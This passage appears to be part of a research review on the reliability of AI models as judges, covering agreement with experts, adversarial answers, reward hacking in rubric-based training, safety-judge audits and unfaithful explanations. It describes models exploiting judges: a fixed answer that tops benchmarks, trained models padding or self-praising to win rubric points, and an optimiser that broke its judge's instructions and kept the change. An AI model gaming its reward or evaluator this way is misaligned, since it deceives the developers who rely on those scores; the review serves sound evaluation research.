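Many professional questions have no answer key, so researchers have to compare the judge with experts. Szymanski and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with experts in dietetics and mental health. According to Krumdick and colleagues, the study found only moderate agreement on a dataset of 25 questions. This is weak evidence about current judges, because the sample was small and GPT-4 is an old model.

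In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own work. Six models answered each task, and two experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities and checked it against a list of requirements. Reading and grading the six answers to one task took around five hours. DeepSeek v4-Pro then did the same scoring and checking.

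The judge agreed with individual experts better than the experts agreed with each other. On overall preference, Kendall's tau was 0.47 between the judge and an expert, and 0.34 between two experts. The judge also put the six models in the same order as the experts did, but it used the scales differently:

| Model | Experts' score | Judge's score | Requirements met, experts | Requirements met, judge |
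|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, so the gap between first and last place grew from 1.10 points to 1.82. Arnal and colleagues argue that this exaggeration produced the high correlation, and that the judge doesn't really represent the average expert. I would put it less strongly in one respect: 

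stretching a judge's scores leaves their order unchanged, so a wider scale alone can't raise a rank correlation. The judge's ranking would have been fine for choosing a model. Someone who wanted to know how many of the requirements Mistral Large meets would have got 27% instead of 38%. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, so others may use the scales differently.

Results for mathematical proofs also differ between simple verdicts and finer scores. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap judges were not measurably worse than the leading models at deciding whether a proof should pass, on a sample of 200 proofs that people had graded. For graded scores, the rank correlation with people's scores was 0.70 to 0.72 for the leading judges and 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap ones.

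The evidence from law is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that a model's grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the human examiners'. The Thai bar exam shows that the right grade can itself be hard to determine. For one answer in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three model judges all gave between 5.5 and 6. The strictest examiner gave almost no credit because the answer left out the decisive section of the law. The models also noticed the omission but treated it as minor. Their scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3 but didn't match any examiner's view of the answer.

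Agreement was much higher in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where each legal question came with an official answer. The judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The raters had the official answer and the relevant laws, so they didn't need legal training, and the judge's task was easier for similar reasons. But in nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected a correct answer, often because it left out details. People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%, so the judge's score was about 10 points too low even with official answers available.

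Experts can also help by writing specific criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Checking each criterion is easier than giving an overall score, but it doesn't make judges' errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 HealthBench decisions that one judge, Jev, got wrong. Three other judges repeated Jev's error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated.

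Better judges may be more likely to share the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models made fewer errors on RewardBench than open models did, but had more of their remaining errors in common, even across companies. Six leading judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five open models raised this to 3.8, though more independent evidence did not always make the majority vote more accurate. A developer without access to physicians or lawyers therefore can't replace them with a unanimous verdict from several of the best models.

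### Other languages

The evidence on other languages is more limited, and much of it doesn't separate the effect of language from that of subject. The Polish and Thai exams test national law, so a judge model could do badly because it is weak in the law, the language, or both.

Translation gives more direct, though tentative, evidence. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for errors in translations where professionals had already marked the errors. Seeing the source text usually helps a judge find errors, but for two language pairs with English as the source, it reduced the share found by 7 to 11 points. The researchers suspect that the source made the judge focus on whether the meaning had survived in a language it handles less well than English, but they did not test this.

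None of these studies shows whether a judge would give the same verdict on the same question and answers in another language. A developer can test this by translating a sample that people have already labelled and counting how many of the judge's verdicts change. A speaker of the language should check the translations first, because a bad translation can make a good answer worse.

### Newer models

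The high JudgeBench scores of 2026 only measure how well judges assess answers GPT-4o wrote in 2024. Today's judges can evidently spot that model's mistakes, but a newer model's may be harder to find. Tan and colleagues tested this by building 270 more pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time. All five judges they tried did worse on these pairs. Claude itself fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, probably because it was now judging questions it could not answer consistently.

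Developers often fine-tune a small model as a judge because it is cheaper to run than a leading model, but the examples of good and bad judgments used to train it become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated what happens to such a judge as new models appear. They divided nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult maths problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three judge models in three different ways on pairs of right and wrong answers from the weaker group.

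All nine resulting judges were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Outdated training may not explain the whole drop, since a stronger model's mistakes could be harder for any judge to spot. A fairer comparison tests these judges and judges retrained on the new answers on the same new answers. The retrained judges were more accurate in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They also did nearly as well as the old judges on the old answers, with differences of −3.3 to +2.1 points, so a developer can usually replace the old judge entirely.

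Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch each time. Singh and colleagues also took three judges trained on the old answers and trained them further on the new ones. Two then scored within a point of a judge trained only on the new answers, and the third scored 3.3 points lower.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on new answers to questions from their training set, by up to 10.2 points. The average loss was about 4.9 points, larger than the 3.6-point loss from the move to stronger models. The judges had probably learned some of the answers to their training questions, which would help them mark any response to those questions. A developer who tests a fine-tuned judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones, even if every answer in the test is new.

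## Whether the proxy holds when prompts or answers are adversarial

When a developer keeps the best-scored of many answers, or trains a model on a judge's scores, the answers that the judge overrates are more likely to survive. People who want a high score, or want to show that a chatbot is unsafe, may also search for such answers on purpose. The harder questions and newer models in the previous section made judging difficult, but nobody had picked those answers to fool a judge. When answers are picked this way, a judge that agreed with people on 96% of ordinary answers can be wrong about half of the ones that remain.

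### Picking the best-scored answer

Suppose a judge accepts every good answer but also 5% of bad ones. A model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, each attempt has an even chance of being good, and on the other 50 the model never gives a good answer. The developer has the model try each question several times and keeps an answer the judge accepts, if there is one.

| Attempts per question | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are good | Judge's verdicts that are right |
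|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 25% | 96% |
| 10 | 70% | 48% | 78% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 48% | 48% |

The first ten attempts help because they find good answers to the questions the model can handle. Further attempts only find bad answers that the judge accepts. The example assumes that the judge's errors are independent across attempts. If the judge instead always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, the outcome depends on how often the model writes that kind.

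Revising a prompt can also exploit a judge's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revision that adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary. This raised the judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

The usual checks can also overstate how well a judge selects answers, even when it chooses among only a few. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation was higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and GPT-5's scores reflected that difference. Picking the answer it scored highest gave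 only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given.

Much of the problem was that GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, versus 21% when it scored them separately. Some of those pairs were very easy, and the advantage of direct comparison was less reliable with four answers to choose from.

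### Safety judges near chance

Researchers test a chatbot's safety by trying to make it comply with harmful requests, and usually let a judge decide which attempts succeeded. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from four open models to 100 harmful requests. The researchers sent the requests either plainly or with one of four known attack methods. The labels ran from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

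The researchers then tested four specialised safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. Another judge scored a harmful Llama reply above a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

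These results are worse than the judges would get on all replies, because people labelled only those that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 of these (22%) as harmful. (The paper gives this share as 78%, but that is the share of harmless replies, and the paper also notes that ratings became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale.) The filter removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept harmless replies that one judge had already misclassified and others might well misclassify too. Because of the filter, the audit also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

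The four judges all date from 2024, and none was a frontier model. The researchers left out proprietary models partly because accounts that submitted harmful requests for judging were often suspended. The audit is therefore good evidence against these classifiers, but weak evidence about how the best judges of 2026 would perform.

However, the filter resembles the way attack studies use judges. These studies commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply. If only 22% of flagged replies are harmful, one flagged reply is weak evidence. With ten flagged replies, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to about 92%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request and correcting success rates for false alarms.

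That correction can change which attack looks strongest. One attack samples up to 10,000 replies per request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

### A fixed answer that beats real models

In the best-known deliberate attack on judges, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2024) submitted a "null model" to three benchmarks described earlier, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A null model is a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text.

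| Benchmark | Fixed answer | Best verified model in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first answers (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A fixed answer, given to every prompt, had a 76.9% win rate on AlpacaEval before correction for length, though a person would reject it every time. Dubois and colleagues had introduced the length correction to make AlpacaEval harder to game, but it raised this answer's win rate because the text was short.

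Texts that merely asked GPT-4 Turbo for a good rating won fewer than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The text that succeeded confused the judge about what it was supposed to compare, and the researchers didn't need to know the benchmark's questions to write it. So a high correlation with human rankings doesn't protect a benchmark against someone who is trying to cheat. The result reveals little about how GPT-4 Turbo judges ordinary answers, and it doesn't show that any real model on the leaderboards had cheated.

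Arena-Hard now has a second version, which uses GPT-4.1 as the default judge. The text from 2024 may not work on a newer judge, but researchers at Meta and Yale soon accidentally found another way for a weak model to reach the top of that benchmark.

### Training on a judge's score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained small judges to imitate a larger one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and then trained chatbots on the small judges' scores. When the small judge scored answers immediately, the chatbots' scores from it kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Small judges that reasoned before scoring produced chatbots that gpt-oss-120b rated very highly.

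The researchers read the answers and found that one of these highly rated chatbots, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse requests in a way that judges scored highly. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, preferred it to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The researchers had put a rule against such tricks in gpt-oss-120b's instructions, but it evidently didn't work. The two kinds of small judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree on ordinary answers, so normal validation would not have predicted how differently they behaved in training.

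Such errors are easier to measure on maths problems, which have an answer key. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school problems, judge its own answers without the key, and learn to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers looked clean but contained arithmetic mistakes, and they did not become longer or messier with training.

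The gap between the judge's score and the true score cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers can be overrated. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right more than three quarters of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, where it was right 89% of the time, training did not inflate the judge's score. The risk for developers is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

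### Medical advice

Recent experiments on open-ended tasks have mostly used substitutes for fresh human ratings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used criteria written by physicians. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a judge scoring each answer by adding up points from a list of criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' criteria, which were not used in training.

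DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria, so the drop does not directly measure what clinicians think. But two judges given no criteria also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text.

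The main fault was that the reward added up points across criteria, so a model could omit the most important advice and make up the lost points with easy extras. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped related criteria and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in a group. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. The same kind of training did not do this damage in writing and dialogue, where both judges preferred the trained models.

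Judges' mistakes on single criteria matter too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the answers. These checkers agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The comparison covered the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met at each checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of these at the start of training and 65% at the end. With gpt-oss-120b, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

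A better judge helps a great deal, but it can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when gpt-oss-120b was the training judge, judges given no rubric preferred the original model to the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

When a model learns to exploit its judge, another judge-based benchmark may not reveal the damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and trained models on its scores. The models learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a judge-based benchmark, with 10.5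 compared with 8.5.

### Which mistakes a model finds

Training can reward a model for exploiting a judge's mistake only if the model exploits it at least occasionally. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore estimate how often training rewards a kind of worthless answer by multiplying how often the model produces it by how often the judge accepts it. Their experiments used 256 answers per training step. At that rate, if the judge accepts one kind 60% of the time but the model writes it once in 1,000 answers, training rewards it about 0.15 times per step. If the judge accepts another kind only 20% of the time but the model writes it in 5% of answers, training rewards it about 2.6 times per step, so the model will probably exploit the second kind first.

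In all 12 main runs where a kind of worthless answer took over, this product correctly predicted which kind would do so first. The judge's error rate alone predicted it in only 6. A high agreement rate on ordinary answers also did not prevent exploitation. A judge that was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on difficult problems, while one that was right on 93.3% was exploited in one of three.

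The researchers had to train the model on the worthless answers beforehand, though. Without this training, the small model they used almost never wrote such answers and did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. Exploitation also occurred only on difficult problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. *RLSR* (2025) is also somewhat reassuring, since models trained against small judges quickly learned to fool them but those trained against GPT-4o did not. That result comes mainly from formal reasoning, and the refusals that fooled GPT-4.1 suggest it doesn't extend to creative writing.

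### Hidden judges and panels

One obvious precaution is to keep the judge secret. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a version of this with Llama 3 8B as the judge. They developed a fixed answer using only reworded versions of the judge's instructions, and it still had a 92.1% win rate under the official ones. A filter for improbable-looking text failed too, because a threshold loose enough to accept GPT-4's normal answers also accepted a fixed answer with a 76.8% win rate.

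Using a different judge for the final evaluation is more helpful, but it may share many of the first judge's weaknesses. Zhou had several judges mark the wrong maths answers from before and after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
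| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, only if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

Shared errors only partly explain why the panel unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Each judge accepted more than half of them, so all three would still have accepted about 47% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Training directly on the panel's verdict did not solve the problem either. A separate judge can still help reveal it. Llama's acceptance rate rose much less than the training judge's, and a developer who saw the two rates diverge would have reason to check the answers.

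Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's worked far better, reducing the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Just telling it to recompute the solution had not helped, much as with GPT-4 in 2023. The method works only for questions that have a single right answer and that the judge can solve. Those conditions are easy to meet in grade-school maths, but not in most tasks developers use judges for.

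The organisers of a 2025 translation contest also combined judges, because developers had tuned some systems to the automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) averages several metrics and model judges. The organisers treated this ranking as provisional and planned to replace it with human assessments.

### Program checks and fresh labels

A developer can also stop the judge from accepting an answer's claims about its own quality without evidence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without meeting them. The researchers had a judge quote the supporting text for each criterion and checked that evidence. The average score of 3,082 suspicious answers fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

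When a program can check something, its result should probably take priority over the judge's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the scoring guide. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the change. A simple check for readable output would have caught this.

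Wahi now lets program checks overrule the model that approves changes, keeps a fixed set of test cases hidden from the system, and plants cases that a system can pass only by cheating. But the approving model still decides questions that no program can settle, and a system that revises a rejected change several times may learn to win approval without improving the change.

New human labels are the most direct check on the judge, but they have to be collected on the answers that survived selection. In the example with 100 attempts per question, the judge would still appear to be right 96% of the time if it were checked against old labels from single attempts. Labeling a hundred of the selected answers would give an estimate that about 48% are good, give or take 10 points, while the judge would rate nearly 100% of them as good.

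Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to use human labels before any optimisation takes place. Several people rate each item in a small sample, and the researchers predict how much human ratings will improve if a developer favours items with high scores from the judge:

predicted gain = A√d + Bd

Here d measures how far the selection shifts the mix of answers away from the original. A reflects how well the judge's scores track human ratings, and a negative B means the gain starts to level off. If A is 1 and B is −1, increasing d tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, raises the gain from 0.09 to 0.22, which is less than two and a half times as much.

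The predictions were more accurate than those of simpler methods, including in a test with GPT-4o as the judge. But Choi and colleagues checked them only up to d = 0.10, and just picking the better-scored of two answers can shift the mix by up to 0.19. In an experiment with actual training, the gain was about half that of ideal reweighting at the same d. The method may help a developer decide whether gentle selection is worthwhile, but it can't predict when a long training run will start to exploit the judge.

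## Whether a judge's explanations explain its verdicts

Zheng and colleagues listed scalability and explainability as the two main benefits of model judges. A judge's explanations might help a developer tell which of its verdicts to trust. These explanations are usually convincing, but they often leave out what influenced the verdict, and there is little evidence that they help people catch mistakes. An explanation can sound sensible without having led to the verdict, and even an accurate one may not help a reader notice that the verdict is wrong.

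### Correction or persuasion

When an annotator's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, the annotator saw GPT-4's explanation and chose one of three responses. Annotators called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases: in 34% they wanted to change their vote, and in 41% they kept it. In the remaining 25% they called GPT-4's judgment wrong.

Some of the changed votes were probably corrections. In one example, the user asked for headlines about bio-energy that took account of its ethical dilemmas, and GPT-4 pointed out that one chatbot's headlines never mentioned ethics. A reader can easily check this, and anyone who had missed it has a good reason to change their vote.

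GPT-4 has written plausible reasons for wrong verdicts. One puzzle stated that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. Two chatbots wrongly denied that bananas cost more than the other two fruits. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and preferred one for explaining the contradiction more clearly. There is no contradiction, and GPT-4 solved the puzzle correctly when asked directly.

The study can't establish how many of the changes were corrections, because most of the questions have no right answer. Annotators also saw an explanation only when they disagreed with GPT-4, so someone who had made the same mistake as GPT-4 never saw an argument for the other answer. This procedure could only raise agreement. If the changed votes had replaced the original ones, an agreement rate of 66% would have risen to about 78%, whether or not GPT-4 was right. A fairer test would also show some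 annotators an explanation for the opposite verdict. If they changed their votes about as often, the 34% would mostly reflect persuasion.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

When GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on Japanese business etiquette, it preferred whichever came first and gave specific reasons each time. With list A first, it praised A for covering dress code and language, which B left out. With list B first, it praised B for covering titles, eye contact and communication styles. These points are accurate, but they can't explain why the verdict changed, because the lists were the same both times. Neither explanation mentions the order of the lists. The prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict, so asking for reasons first doesn't guarantee that they determine the verdict.

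Recent judges are much less sensitive to order, but researchers have run similar tests with other irrelevant details. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added false labels, such as a note that one answer was from 2025 and the other from 1950, to 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. On the factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. The same swap changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate by 16 percentage points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

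Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. The table gives some of their results. The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first answer when the two labels swapped places.

| Judge | Labels | Material | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
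| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the labels barely changed its choices. A developer who searched the explanations for signs of bias would therefore have suspected racial bias in Qwen3 and missed a much larger bias in Claude 3 Haiku.

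Both studies required the judge to output its choice before its reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. A judge that reasons first might mention the labels more often. Considering a date can also be reasonable, since a factual answer from 1950 may be obsolete, but then the explanation should mention it.

Weaker evidence suggests that labels can change an explanation even when the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (*Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026) gave five small open models two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of program. Where the verdict did not change, up to about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations used language that fitted the labels. For three of the other models, the figure was 10% or less.

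### People's reasons are unreliable too

Human annotators' explanations are not a dependable standard either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 crowd workers to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. The workers failed to report 91% of these swaps. One worker had chosen an account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but then praised the swapped answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

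The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so the workers had to rely on memory. Some may have noticed a swap without objecting, but many evidently wrote reasons for a choice they had not made.

Wu then told 15 model judges that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models could usually detect the error by rereading their earlier reasons. When the first reply contained only the letter of the chosen answer, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still detected nearly every error. A developer who wants reasons should ask for them along with the verdict, because some judges will later defend a verdict they never gave.

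### Whether reasons help people find mistakes

An explanation that omits the real cause of a verdict can still be useful if it points to something a person can check. To test this, researchers need questions with known answers, and they need to look separately at the cases where the judge is wrong. Suppose people alone are right 70% of the time and the judge is right 80%. If people copy the judge, their accuracy rises to 80%, but they don't catch any of its mistakes.

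The MT-Bench study did not measure this. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger controlled experiment on a related question, how annotators are affected by seeing a model's labels without its reasons. In the experiment, 410 crowd workers assigned themes to quotes from community conversations on topics such as vaccines. Some saw labels suggested by a model, and others worked alone.

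GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. On the main dataset, workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. With the suggestions, workers felt more confident and often adopted GPT-4's labels, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. GPT-4's measured performance also rose significantly when the researchers evaluated it against these labels. A developer who lets annotators see a judge's verdicts before labeling will therefore overestimate how well the judge agrees with people.

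Adding reasons could reduce this anchoring by giving annotators something to check, or increase it by making the suggestion more persuasive. The second possibility is of some concern because, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved far more wrong answers after a model had learned to argue for them better.

The simplest precaution is to record the person's own verdict first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own decision. The output helped identify some examples they had missed, such as a complaint in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian. This order keeps the human label independent, and annotators can still use the model to find oversights.

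People's impression of whether an explanation helped them is also unreliable. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarised a harm-detecting judge's behaviour as a short set of rules and checked them against its verdicts. Users found these rules significantly more useful than those from a simpler method, but understood the judge only marginally better. The rules matched the judge's behaviour closely, but users struggled to follow them.

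Asking a second model to check a judge's reasons doesn't work well unless the question is specific. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a system had refused a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two scores. The researchers also asked them a question with a verifiable answer, which was whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna rated an explanation that would work higher than one that wouldn't 97% of the time, but Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time.

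A developer could test a judge's reasons in a similar way. If the judge marks an answer down for lacking examples, the developer can add examples and see whether the verdict changes.

### Criteria that change during grading

Some of the annotators who changed their votes on MT-Bench may have done so because the judge's explanation drew their attention to a quality they cared about but hadn't considered, not because it corrected them or persuaded them against their better judgment. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often discover their criteria by looking at answers.

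In one study, nine software practitioners set up automatic checks for a model that extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool selected the checks that best matched their marks. When they saw new kinds of bad output, five participants added or wanted to add criteria, and reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had at first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. Another wasn't sure whether the model should list Nike when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

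Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before looking at outputs. This is a problem for anyone who writes a rubric in advance and treats the first human labels as a fixed standard, because the first and last labels may follow different rules. One participant gave bad marks to outputs they considered acceptable, to be consistent with their earlier marks. The study was small and covered one simple task, but the problem is probably worse for tasks with vaguer goals.

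Revised criteria are not necessarily better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar drift in the criteria used by experts, lay users and models, and raises the possibility that the drift was partly a reaction to peculiarities of the outputs they saw. Developers can guard against this by testing the revised criteria on new answers, then relabelling the old answers if the criteria still work.

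### Rubrics and quoted evidence

An itemised rubric explains part of a verdict if a program adds up the points, because a reader can see exactly which items lowered the score. The rubric doesn't show why the judge considered an item met, but a quotation from the judged text can help. *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for teachers who review AI feedback on students' code, shows which conditions of a criterion the feedback met and highlights the matching text. A teacher can then see why the tool revised a piece of feedback, and add examples if the tool matched the wrong words.

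Giving a judge a list of criteria without requiring evidence can make its explanations worse. Tapwal and colleagues compared a plain prompt, a prompt that listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and an evidence-first procedure in which the judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, could not change them afterwards, and had to base its scores on them alone. When the researchers padded one of two equivalent summaries, 30% to 55% of the explanations from the plain prompt praised qualities suggested by the padding. The range was 48% to 70% with the list of criteria and 15% to 26% with the evidence-first procedure. The judges may have treated the padding as evidence of completeness. The results come from small models and have no confidence intervals, so they don't show that every rubric has this effect.

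For some criteria, developers can replace the judge with a few lines of code that show exactly how the verdict is reached. Several participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues wanted to read the code themselves. For the hashtag criterion, the tool wrote a check that looked for the # character. This suited a participant who wanted Nike listed without the symbol, but not one who wanted Nike left out. Anyone who can read the code can see that it checks only for the symbol, whereas a judge's written explanation might hide this.

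### Judges that run checks

Judges that run code or look up sources before they decide also leave a record of what they found. One such judge, described by You et al., extracts the clinical findings from a report and has to cite them when scoring it. Unlike a written rationale, this record lets another person repeat the check and see whether the result is the same.

This evidence helps most when the answer depends on something outside the text, such as whether a program works. You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains when the task was to predict preferences. That isn't very surprising, since a tool can check little when the question is which of two travel blogs someone prefers.

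Even strong evidence doesn't always determine the verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools to check whether an AI agent had completed a task, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the judge and the type of task, the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, a judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the task as failed.

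The researchers had three models classify these reversals. In 67% to 75% of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated properly, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open models more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence.

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
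|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of verdicts that the agent had failed | 16% | 29% |

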